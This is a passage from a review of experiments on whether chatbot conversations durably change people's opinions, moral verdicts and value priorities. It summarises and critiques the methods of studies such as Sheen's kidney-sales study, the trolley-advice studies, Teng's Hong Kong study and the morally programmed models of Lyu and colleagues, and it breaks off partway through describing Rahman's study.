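Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, compared four kinds of argument directly. In the first experiment, 632 Americans rated how far they supported letting people buy and sell kidneys, from 1 to 9. Most of them then spent about four minutes with a chatbot running GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which argued for legal sales in one of four ways:

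- The utilitarian version stressed the lives that sales would save.
- The deontological version, which reasoned from rights and duties, stressed people's right to make decisions about their own bodies.
- The emotional version asked people to picture the suffering of patients and their families.
- The narrative version told a story. In one sample conversation, it was about Leila, a young woman in a mountain village who needs a kidney.

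A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view, and their support hardly changed at any point. The table gives effect sizes (d), here the average change in support divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes:

| Argument | Right after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19* | 0.25* |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14* | 0.08* |
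| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17* | 0.18* | 0.07* |
| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24* |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

All four versions raised support at first. The two that appealed to reason raised it by 0.55 points on average, and the emotional and narrative versions by 0.58, so neither approach had a clear advantage.

Sheen reports that only narrative arguments were still effective after seven weeks, but the table doesn't show that stories last longer than other arguments. Researchers usually accept an effect as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. At seven weeks, that figure was 4.5% for stories and 8% for utilitarian arguments, so only stories met the threshold, although the two effects were almost the same size. A direct comparison found no sign that one kind of argument lasted better than another. It's also unclear whether any of the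 effects lasted seven weeks, because by then the four chatbot groups combined no longer differed reliably from the control group.

None of the four versions relied mainly on facts and evidence, so the experiment can't show whether facts would have been more persuasive. It also didn't separate moral appeals from beliefs about consequences. In Sheen's sample conversations, all four chatbots claimed that legal sales would help patients get kidneys. Even the deontological one, after defending personal liberty, added that sales would save more lives. Someone in any of the four groups could have come to support kidney sales because they believed sales would help patients, without any change in their values.

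In a second experiment, about 570 people discussed either kidney sales or free trade with a chatbot running GPT-4o, while a control group of about 290 only wrote about their own view. A week later, chatbot users who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their minds slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. If people can keep an opinion after forgetting the argument for it, it is harder to interpret what happens when false claims are corrected. An opinion that survives a correction may rest on a changed value, or the person may have forgotten that it depended on the claim.

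### How moral reframing borrows a value

In moral reframing, the speaker finds something the listener already cares about and connects a position to it. The technique depends on the listener's values staying as they are, although it sounds like the one most likely to change them. Hackenburg and colleagues took it from work by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who presented it in 2019 as a way of communicating across political divides.

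Suppose Frank, a retired soldier, opposes a wind farm near his town. He cares a great deal about national security and very little about the climate. A chatbot tells him that wind power would make the country less dependent on gas from a hostile neighbour. Before this, his attitude to the wind farm was −1.5 in the expectancy-value formula. He values security at +4 and now sees a 0.6 chance that the wind farm will improve it, which adds 2.4 (4 × 0.6) and brings his attitude to +0.9.

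Frank now supports the wind farm, but he still cares very little about the climate. If the town proposes insulating its library to cut emissions, he will be no keener on the idea than before. If the hostile neighbouring country becomes an ally, he may go back to opposing the wind farm. If a chatbot had made him care about the climate, he would be keener on insulating the library too, and his support for the wind farm wouldn't depend on relations with that country.

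Some of the chatbots in Sheen's second experiment argued much like this, telling both Democrats and Republicans that a policy they disliked, kidney sales, served values they already held. They appealed to compassion and the dignity of individual choice with Democrats, and to free markets and personal responsibility with Republicans.

Repeated reframing might still strengthen the value it appeals to. If Frank's chatbot justifies everything from wind farms to school budgets by citing the threat from abroad, he may become more preoccupied with security. That would be a change in his value priorities, though the chatbot didn't need it to persuade him. Sheen's participants had only one conversation each, so the experiments couldn't detect such a gradual change.

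### An experiment on moral framing

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to isolate the effect of moral framing. They asked 336 Americans how much the United States should spend on defence, on a scale from 1 (much less) to 8 (much more). Each person then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and answered the question again. One chatbot argued for a cut, one argued for an increase and one stayed neutral. Wise and colleagues report that all three gave the same accurate facts and differed only in their moral framing.

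Average ratings fell by 0.44 points after a chatbot argued for a cut, rose by 0.18 after one argued for an increase, and fell by 0.25 after the neutral conversation. Only the chatbot that argued for an increase had an effect reliably different from that of the neutral conversation.

Wise and colleagues' instructions to the two persuading chatbots differed in more than moral framing. Both chatbots were told to appeal to fiscal conservatism, which means being careful with public money, but one was to use it to argue for a cut and the other for an increase. A test of moral framing needs to vary the value while keeping the conclusion the same. For example, two chatbots could argue for the same cut with the same figures, one because waste is irresponsible and the other because war is wrong.

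The chatbots probably didn't give people the same facts, either. Some liberals who came to support higher spending had learned from their chatbot about the military's role in building infrastructure and developing technology.

The experiment offers some evidence on whether the change spread, because participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment. If the case for a defence cut had made people value thrift more in general, they should have wanted to spend less on some of these too. The three groups didn't differ reliably on any of them. That fits with the chatbots having appealed to people's existing concern for public money without strengthening it, though with only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small change.

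Wise and colleagues also report that framing often backfired when it clashed with people's values. They count 32 of the 62 liberals who heard the case for higher defence spending as cases of this. But those 32 didn't change their ratings, and many were already at or near the bottom of the scale. Of the 62, 7 (11%) lowered their rating, compared with 13% of liberals who talked with the neutral chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after hearing the case for a cut, but so did 9 of 35 after a neutral conversation. Some participants argued angrily with the chatbot, but the ratings show little sign that it moved people away from the position it defended.

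### Can facts change values?

Even if facts persuade people best, their values may still change. The instructions describe how a chatbot argues, not what changes in the listener. Moral reframing appeals to values people already hold, so if it had beaten facts in the British trials, that wouldn't have been evidence of new values. Its poor performance also isn't evidence that values are hard to change.

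Facts and moral appeals also overlap more than the comparison suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues could check the claim "People without cars breathe the fumes too" and count it as information, but it is also an appeal to fairness. In Haidt's theory, facts persuade people by triggering new intuitions, and the number of children in hospital with asthma could easily do that.

A chatbot can also influence which values seem to be at stake by choosing which facts to mention, even if everything it says would pass a fact-check. Suppose it tells Ruth ten facts about how the traffic charge affects children's lungs, but doesn't mention the hospital's cleaners, who finish work at three in the morning, when there are no buses. Ruth comes to see the charge as a question of children's health. If the ten facts had been about the cleaners, she might have seen it as a question of fairness to low-paid workers.

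Wise and colleagues found some signs of this when they compared the reasons people gave before and after talking with a chatbot. One conservative first said the defence budget was about right, but after hearing the case for an increase, wanted more money for AI to make the country "unstoppable". The researchers counted 125 of the 336 participants as justifying their position differently afterwards. Some of these participants had talked with the neutral chatbot, though, so just discussing a subject may bring other values to mind. People can also give a new reason for an opinion without caring more about that reason in the rest of their lives.

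If the same chatbot answers Ruth's questions for years and keeps choosing facts about health, she may start to put health first in decisions that have nothing to do with traffic. The answers would then have changed her value priorities, even though each one gave her only facts. Researchers can't estimate how likely this is by studying any single conversation.

### Where moral appeals might work better

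The issues in the British trials may also have favored factual arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues picked their first ten statements partly because public support for them was moderate, which left opinions room to move in either direction. The later list covered subjects such as mortgage rates and public sector pay. Most people want affordable housing but disagree about how to get it, so facts are useful. Facts may be less persuasive to someone who thinks selling a body part is degrading. In Sheen's sample conversations, a user calls kidney sales "immoral and inhumane", and the utilitarian chatbot replies by citing safeguards and shorter waiting times. Someone who objects to the sale itself could accept those points and still object. The 27% advantage is an average over hundreds of issues, so moral appeals could be more persuasive on some of them.

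Another possibility is that the models were bad at moral appeals. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to these techniques as the models used them, and suggest that people may find an AI less empathic than a person. Deep canvassing also leaves a chatbot less time to argue in a short conversation, because it first asks about the person's views. Storytelling could go wrong too. By the end of Sheen's sample story, the chatbot mistakenly describes Leila, who needs a kidney, as a voluntary donor. More recent models would probably avoid that mistake.

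Moral reframing also requires knowing what the listener values. In some of the British conversations, the model started with the person's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes their age, education and politics. This increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average compared with starting with no information about the person, which counts against the idea that a well-informed AI could exploit a hidden weak spot in everyone. But the average covers all eight instructions, and the information may have helped moral reframing more than it helped a list of facts. The model also had much less information than a chatbot could learn from someone who confided in it every evening for a year.

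## Experiments on moral judgments

Philosophers' moral dilemmas usually leave no room to dispute the facts. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. If a chatbot changes someone's verdict on such a case, it may have changed one of their moral principles, but the person may instead be following advice, picturing the scene differently or answering less consistently than they think.

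### Advice on the trolley problem

The first experiment took place three weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received arguments both for and against. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking for a verdict. In the footbridge version of the dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge, 63% approved of pushing him after reading an argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading an argument against it. Overall, 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without advice. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

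A later experiment suggests that ChatGPT's recommendations, rather than its arguments, influenced people. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave some of their 1,269 participants ChatGPT's recommendation without the argument. Approval of pushing the stranger was 77% or 23%, depending on the recommendation, compared with 70% or 27% when the argument was included. A recommendation alone doesn't offer a principle to adopt, so these participants probably followed it just to avoid a hard choice.

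Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found much the same with an everyday problem. Someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. An AI adviser recommended taking the higher price. Some participants also got sensible reasons, while others got only a restatement of the problem. Across these two groups, judgments moved 8.4 points towards breaking the promise on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the groups. A third group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when sold cheaply, and moved about 7 points towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

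Giving reasons seemed to matter in an experiment in Moscow. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had people answer a series of dilemmas aloud after hearing recordings presented as an AI. Participants conformed more when the voice added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning than when it gave only an answer (d = 0.80), and almost as much as when six actors on a video call all gave the same answer. But a sentence about "the principle of double effect" may persuade people just by making the voice sound expert. The experiment took place in one session, so it's unclear whether anyone kept the new view.

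*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) compared Japanese participants who received advice with an earlier group who received none. Advice changed verdicts on diverting the trolley but had no detectable effect on verdicts about pushing the stranger off the footbridge, although the American participants had been easy to sway on that question.

### Five-minute talks about minor wrongs

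*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng and colleagues, used real conversations and followed people for two weeks. Its 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a man loudly telling his wife that her cooking is awful. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

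For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who returned after two weeks and had been pushed in both directions:

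| Acts | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 people who returned, ratings of the acts for which the chatbot argued for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

The researchers took some steps to keep participants from changing their ratings out of politeness. The experimenter didn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and told participants so. Participants also found the two chatbots about equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. But participants rated an act, discussed only that act for five minutes and then had to rate it again, so they could easily have guessed that a new answer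 would be welcome.

### How much regression to the mean could explain

The persuading chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean moves ratings in the same direction. The formula from the section on measurement gives a rough idea of its size. Take 5.4, the average first rating in the neutral condition, as the mean, and suppose reliability is 0.8. Without any persuasion, the expected later ratings are

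5.4 + 0.8 × (7.49 − 5.4) = 7.07 for the acts people judged harshly, and

5.4 + 0.8 × (3.19 − 5.4) = 3.63 for the acts they judged mildly.

For the shift towards leniency, regression to the mean would produce a fall of 0.42 points, and the actual fall after two weeks was 0.52. For the shift towards strictness, it would produce a rise of 0.44, and the actual rise was 1.48. So regression could account for most of the first lasting shift, but less than a third of the second. To explain all of the second, the ratings' reliability would have to be about 0.33, meaning that two thirds of the differences between people's ratings were momentary.

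The steady average in the neutral condition doesn't rule out drift in individual ratings, because high ratings drifting down could cancel out low ratings drifting up. In their supplement, Teng and colleagues split the neutral ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed detectably over the five minutes of chat, while the ratings that the chatbot argued about did. This is good evidence that the conversations changed people's answers at first.

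The two-week result is weaker. By then, the neutral ratings that began above 5 had also fallen, while those the chatbot had argued down had stayed about the same. This suggests that the gap between them was closing, although the supplement presents the result as proof that persuasion lasted. A better test would compare the total change from first rating to follow-up in the two sets of high ratings. The supplement reports only separate tests for the two halves of that period.

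The study's overall "persuasion index" has a related problem. The index is the average change as a share of the first rating. In the persuasion condition, it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive, but in the neutral condition, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Random drift can therefore look like persuasion in the persuasion condition but mostly cancel out in the neutral one. Suppose someone rates two acts 7 and 3, then drifts to 6.6 and 3.4 for no reason. The index would be (0.4/7 + 0.4/3)/2, or about 0.10, in the persuasion condition, but only (−0.4/7 + 0.4/3)/2, or about 0.04, in the neutral condition.

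The reported effect sizes are also hard to trust. They run from d = 0.18 for the index right after the conversation to d = 2.27 for strictness two weeks later, which the abstract reports as 2.07. Dividing the changes in the table by the typical spread of the ratings at the two times gives about 0.95 for strictness, both right after and at the follow-up, and about 0.5 for leniency. These are still sizeable effects for a five-minute chat, but they don't support the claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks, and the study's own tests found no significant difference between the last two ratings.

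### What a changed rating may mean

Even if the shift towards strictness was real and lasted, it may not have been a change of principle. The researchers told the chatbot to bring up considerations such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives when arguing for strictness, and motives, pressure and reversible consequences when arguing for leniency. The one-sentence descriptions don't specify any of these details. A participant might at first picture the manager's relative as a clerk in a low-stakes job, then picture her as a nurse after the chatbot mentions people who depend on her work. The participant would then judge the promotion more harshly, but only because their assumptions about the facts had changed.

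The chatbot also argued against each participant's own ratings, not for a consistent moral principle. If a participant rated the rude husband 8 and the manager 3, it would excuse the husband and condemn the manager. Teng and colleagues see the fact that the same people moved in both directions as evidence that the chatbot caused the changes. This is also a reason to doubt that the participants became stricter or more lenient in general.

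Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, which might have shown whether their new views had consequences. The chatbot had no consistent effect on these ratings. Right after the conversation, the overall index for punishment moved slightly in the chatbot's direction, but the difference was gone two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings didn't change significantly at any point. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 4.25, but only the rise by the follow-up was statistically significant. Teng and colleagues note that they had told the chatbot to target immorality, not punishment. That may well explain the result, but someone who had truly come to see favouritism as a serious wrong would probably want it punished more, even if the chatbot hadn't mentioned punishment.

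### Older adults and counterarguments

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) has similar problems because each participant saw an argument against the verdict they had just given. The researchers gave the two trolley dilemmas to 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Each participant gave a verdict on a six-point scale, watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the other side, read the argument aloud and gave a second verdict.

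The table shows the share who switched sides:

| Dilemma | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley | 23% | 39% |
| Pushing the stranger | 32% | 41% |

The age difference might be due to chance (p = 0.08), though older people's ratings of diverting the trolley moved significantly further than younger people's. Among the older adults, those who changed their verdict on pushing the stranger scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. People who found the decision difficult were more likely to change their verdict in both dilemmas. People who were less confident in their first verdict were also more likely to change it, but only on diverting the trolley. Neither trust in AI nor experience with chatbots made a detectable difference.

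There was no control group, so some people may have switched without being persuaded, especially those who had first answered "somewhat appropriate" and needed to move only one step. Some may also have switched out of politeness, because an experimenter reminded each person of their first answer, had them read the opposing case aloud and then asked again. Older people may be easier to persuade, or they may find it more awkward to dismiss something they have just read out to a researcher. Only 12% of the older group had used a chatbot before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so novelty may also have affected their answers.

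Even if everyone who changed their verdicts was sincere, they probably didn't adopt a new principle. Most participants approved of diverting the trolley and disapproved of pushing the stranger. Anyone who held both views heard an argument against sacrificing one person to save five in the first case, and an argument for it in the second. If they accepted both arguments, they ended up willing to push a man off a bridge but not to pull a switch. They more likely considered each argument on its own and found it hard to answer. Tamura and colleagues didn't follow up with participants, so it is unknown how long the new verdicts lasted.

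### Separating rules from outcomes

To test whether a chatbot can teach a principle, researchers need a chatbot that consistently argues for the same principle and a measure that covers many cases. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used both in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as that it is wrong to kill (deontology), and one that reasoned from what would be best for people overall (utilitarianism).

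Their measure was process dissociation, a 1991 procedure by the psychologist Larry Jacoby that Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*. In an ordinary dilemma, someone who refuses to push the stranger may care a lot about the rule against killing, or may care little about the five people on the track. Process dissociation separates these two possibilities, which can't be done from the verdict alone.

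The method therefore uses two kinds of dilemma, incongruent and congruent. Causing harm breaks a rule in both, but it leads to a better outcome only in the incongruent kind. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the example of torturing a person to stop a bomb, which is an incongruent dilemma if it is a pipe bomb and a congruent one if it is a paint bomb.

The calculation assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability *U*. When outcomes don't decide the matter, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts it. Deciding by outcomes leads to rejection in congruent dilemmas but to acceptance in incongruent ones, so

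P(reject | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and the second line then gives *D*:

*U* = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

*D* = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − *U*).

If Ruth rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones, her outcome score is *U* = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, and her rule score is *D* = 0.6/0.7 = 0.86.

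Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task to do at the same time lowered only the outcome score, and encouraging empathy raised only the rule score.

The rule score measures more than respect for rules, though. Tamura and colleagues note that verdicts on dilemmas may also reflect a general preference for doing nothing. Someone who says no to every drastic act, out of caution or squeamishness, would reject the harm in every dilemma of both kinds and score *U* = 0 and *D* = 1, the same as someone who follows rules perfectly.

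### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In the first of the two experiments by Lyu and colleagues, 124 people judged ten dilemmas of each kind on their own. A week later, they discussed all 20 with either the rule-based or the outcome-based model, giving a verdict after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 dilemmas alone again. The table gives average scores, standardized so that 0 is about the average for the whole experiment and 1 is one standard deviation:

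| Model and score | Before | With the model | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based: rule score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based: outcome score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based: rule score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based: outcome score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised users' scores on its own principle and had no detectable effect on their scores on the other. Right after the discussions, users of the rule-based model had higher rule scores than users of the outcome-based model (d = 0.90), and users of the outcome-based model had higher outcome scores (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, these differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or about 59% and 74% of their initial size.

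This is better evidence than the Hong Kong study's. Lyu and colleagues assigned people to the models at random, regardless of their first answers, so regression to the mean should have affected both groups equally. The models also argued for the same principle 20 times.

However, the first experiment had no group without a model. Comparing two groups that heard opposite arguments shows that the models made a difference, but not how much of it came from each. People might also have answered differently the third time because they had already thought about the dilemmas twice.

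The bigger problem is that the follow-up used the same dilemmas people had already discussed. Suppose Ruth follows the rule-based model's advice on all 20 dilemmas and repeats those answers from memory two weeks later. Her rule score would go up even if she hadn't learned a general principle. This could have happened, since people in the trolley and laptop experiments followed bare recommendations. Researchers could rule it out by having people discuss ten of the dilemmas and then testing them on the other ten.

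Lyu and colleagues argue that an effect lasting two weeks suggests internalization rather than compliance. But in Kelman's experiment, influence counted as internalization only if it lasted when people were no longer thinking about the speaker. Getting the same 20 dilemmas from the same researchers effectively reminds people of the chatbot. People who had guessed the study's purpose could also give the expected answers again.

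The outcome score is the difference between how often people reject harm that does no good and how often they reject harm that leads to a better outcome. Among users of the rule-based model, this score barely changed while the rule score rose, so they must have become more likely to reject both kinds of harm. They may have become more attached to rules, or more reluctant to approve of anything drastic. Users of the outcome-based model became more willing to accept harm when it led to a better outcome and less willing when it didn't, which general reluctance can't explain. They may have come to judge by outcomes, or they may have been following the model's advice case by case.

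The outcome-based model's effect may have been a little larger than the figures suggest, because the researchers had to exclude one person from the first experiment and four from the second whose answers agreed perfectly with that model. These people rejected the harm in every congruent dilemma and accepted it in every incongruent one, which gives *U* = 1 and makes the formula for *D* divide by zero.

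### Eleven policies nobody had discussed

The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a principle carries over to new issues. It also added a control group who judged the dilemmas alone. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 11 policies and how likely they were to vote for each. The models had not been set up to discuss these policies, which included compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia, a ban on private guns and the use of torture against terrorists.

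The rule-based model raised rule scores compared with the control group (d = 0.77), and the outcome-based model raised outcome scores (d = 0.67). Lyu and colleagues report that the higher rule scores in turn reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction was 0.52 points, for a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion. The higher outcome scores had no detectable effect on support for any policy.

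These are indirect effects from a mediation analysis, which multiplies two numbers. The first is how much the model raised people's rule scores, which was 0.63. The second is how much lower people's support for a policy tends to be when their rule score is one point higher. For the abortion policy, an indirect effect of −0.52 implies that this second number is about −0.83:

0.63 × (−0.83) = −0.52.

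Random assignment makes the first number trustworthy, but not the second, which is a correlation. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* reports that people with high rule scores also tend to be more religious. Religious Americans are more likely to oppose abortion. If religion explains the correlation, the multiplication would still give −0.52, but raising someone's rule score with a chatbot wouldn't change their view of abortion, because it wouldn't make them religious.

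A simpler and stronger test would compare average support for the policies, to see whether it was lower among people who had talked with the rule-based model than in the control group. Since assignment was random, a clear difference would show that the conversations had affected views on new issues. The main results include only the indirect effects, so the claim that the model changed people's politics depends on the correlation.

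It is also odd that one set of moral rules should count against every policy on the list. A rule against killing might lead someone to oppose the death penalty, but a rule about people's right to control their own bodies should make free choice on abortion more attractive. Lyu and colleagues predicted the pattern, reasoning that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. But every policy was new, so a general reluctance to act would produce the same result without any change in moral principles. Wording some of the policies as a return to the old arrangement would help to distinguish between these explanations.

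The outcome-based model didn't change people's views on policy, but this isn't strong evidence that their values stayed the same. Two people who come to care more about overall welfare could still disagree about a gun ban if one thinks it would save lives and the other thinks it would leave people defenceless.

### Verdicts or principles?

Both studies with a follow-up found changes two weeks later, so changes in moral judgments can last for weeks, which is the first of the five tests. In the Hong Kong study, though, only the shift towards strictness was clearly too large for regression to the mean to explain. Neither study rules out that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

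The most important test of whether a principle has changed is whether people's views also change on issues the conversation never touched. Teng and colleagues asked only about the same eight acts. Lyu and colleagues did ask about new issues, by having people rate policies, but their analysis doesn't establish that the conversations changed those ratings, and people rated the policies in the same session as the dilemmas.

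None of these studies corrected anything the chatbot had said. Corrections are harder with a dilemma than with a conspiracy theory because there are few facts to correct, but the researchers in the Hong Kong study could have told participants at the follow-up that the manager's relative did a minor job and that no one else had wanted the promotion. Participants' ratings should then have dropped back if they had become stricter because they imagined serious harm, but they should have kept objecting if they had come to care more about fairness in general.

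The verdicts also have no real consequences, because the dilemmas are hypothetical, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge or break a promise to an uncle. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when their choices had a real payoff. Researchers could test whether users of the rule-based model hold a moral commitment by giving them a chance, some weeks later, to earn a few pounds by breaking a promise to another participant.

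The experiments so far show that chatbots can change moral verdicts, sometimes for at least two weeks. The result that looks most like a new principle came from the outcome-based model, whose users distinguished more sharply between useful and useless harm across 20 dilemmas. But they had discussed all 20 with the model, and nobody has yet tested whether they would judge new dilemmas the same way.

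## Experiments on value priorities

Experiments on beliefs, opinions and moral verdicts give only indirect evidence about changes in people's values. Other researchers have asked people directly about their values, before and after trying to change them. Most of this work is older than chatbots, and it gives an idea of how much such attempts change people's answers.

### Confronting people with a contradiction

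In the late 1960s, Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University developed a method called value self-confrontation. Students ranked a list of values that included freedom and equality. The researchers told students who ranked freedom high and equality low that this meant they wanted freedom for themselves but not for other people, and that opponents of civil rights showed the widest gap between the two values (Brown, 1972, *Attitude Change and Values*).

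Psychologists who wanted to change someone's mind usually created an inconsistency, for example by getting the person to act against their own views. Rokeach instead pointed out one that was already there. He expected people to change when an inconsistency made them dissatisfied with themselves. He also expected a change in values to spread to attitudes, because he thought a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, which determine many or all of those attitudes.

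In a thesis on changing values by persuasion, Hollen cites work by Rokeach in which such changes lasted a year or more. In Hollen's own experiment, a persuasive message changed how important people considered "a world of beauty", and the change had grown slightly a month later.

These results easily meet the standard of lasting for weeks, but a demand effect could also last that long if students remember the lesson when they see the same list again.

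*The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) tested whether televised self-confrontation could influence viewers' beliefs and behaviour. Television reaches far more people than a classroom, but everyone gets the same message, and viewers choose whether to watch. A chatbot could reach as many people and confront each one with a contradiction of their own. For example, it could point out to a user that he says his family comes first but has asked for help with work on forty evenings in a row.

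### Half an hour in praise of kindness

Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, tried to make benevolence more important to people without making them feel bad about themselves. They ran three experiments with 142 undergraduates from the United States and Israel. In a 30-minute session, participants read evidence that caring about others is good for people and more common than most of them think. They then went through a checklist of helpful acts, described a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. A control group did a similar exercise about how flexible personality is.

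*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which caring for others became more important to participants right after a value-manipulation task (d = 0.53). In another experiment, participants became more willing to volunteer (d = 0.64). In a third, the change in values was still there four weeks later (d = 0.43).

The ratio of 0.43 to 0.53 (81%) is not a reliable measure of how much of the effect persisted, because the two figures come from different people and the experiment with the four-week follow-up had no measurement straight after the exercise. The figures are also rough, since the groups were small, averaging about two dozen people.

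Demand effects are a bigger worry. Participants who have just spent half an hour praising kindness know which answers the researchers would like, and may still remember a month later. They were also more willing to volunteer, which is harder to explain as politeness, although offering to help takes less effort than helping.

### Two follow-ups in 25 experiments

Arieli and colleagues' work is part of a larger body of research. Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, that tried to change values as Schwartz defines them. The effects were mostly small to medium. The table gives some of the immediate ones:

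| What participants did | What became more important | d |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at ten pictures of Western culture | Values focused on oneself | 0.40 |
| Looked at ten pictures of Chinese culture | Values focused on others and on social order | 0.43 |
| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Universalism | 0.40 |
| Did the benevolence exercise | Caring for others | 0.53 |
| Gave reasons for or against equality, then argued against an attack on it | Equality | 0.57 |

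The people who looked at the pictures were familiar with both cultures. Ten pictures had nearly as much effect as half an hour of reading and writing, which is surprising. If people's general priorities were that easy to change, a holiday or a film would change them too.

In another experiment, participants compared their own ranking of values with a made-up ranking attributed to their peers, read a short essay about the peers' supposed top value, and wrote down why their peers might prize it. That value became more important to them and the opposite values on Schwartz's circle became less important, as should happen if priorities really change. But the experiment relied on a false claim about participants' peers, and nobody measured whether the change lasted after they learned the ranking was made up.

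Only two of the 25 experiments measured values again weeks or months later. One was the four-week study by Arieli and colleagues. In the other, Japanese participants imagined how they would feel if they lived up to each of their values, and many of the values became more important to them. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that the last two increases lasted because Japanese politicians were talking a lot about justice and order at the time.

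The largest changes came from an experiment in which four people spent 180 days sealed in a simulated space station. Benevolence rose and universalism fell, each by about two standard deviations. This fits the idea that a new way of life changes people more than a task does. It also fits the idea that people who live close together come to care more about each other and less about humanity. But the sample is too small to support much generalization to other people.

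Most participants in the 25 experiments were students, and Russo and colleagues warn that failed experiments often go unpublished. The true effects may therefore be smaller than those in the table.

### What is on someone's mind

The pictures make more sense if a value can influence people without becoming more important to them in general. Russo and colleagues distinguish between making a value more accessible, so that it comes to mind more easily, and making it more important. A film can bring pleasure to mind even for someone who doesn't value pleasure much. If a researcher asks about her values as she leaves the cinema, she will probably rate pleasure higher than she would have that morning.

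In Kiley and Vaisey's settled dispositions model, the film is a passing influence and her baseline stays the same. Distinguishing a passing influence from a changed baseline requires a second questionnaire, given after the film has faded from her mind.

A passing influence can still affect what people do. In one study that Russo and colleagues describe, students were more likely to cooperate in a virtual game after researchers reminded them of caring values, and more likely to compete after a reminder of values such as success. Bardi and Goodwin call this the automatic route to value change, because it starts without a conscious decision.

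### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman and colleagues extended this research to chatbots. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Three groups talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the fourth read a fixed text.

Everyone gave written advice on three real dilemmas, taken from posts on the website Reddit:

- Someone has an offer of a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but would rather stay where they are, and so would their partner.
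- An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.
- A 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours away from home, where he pays half the rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

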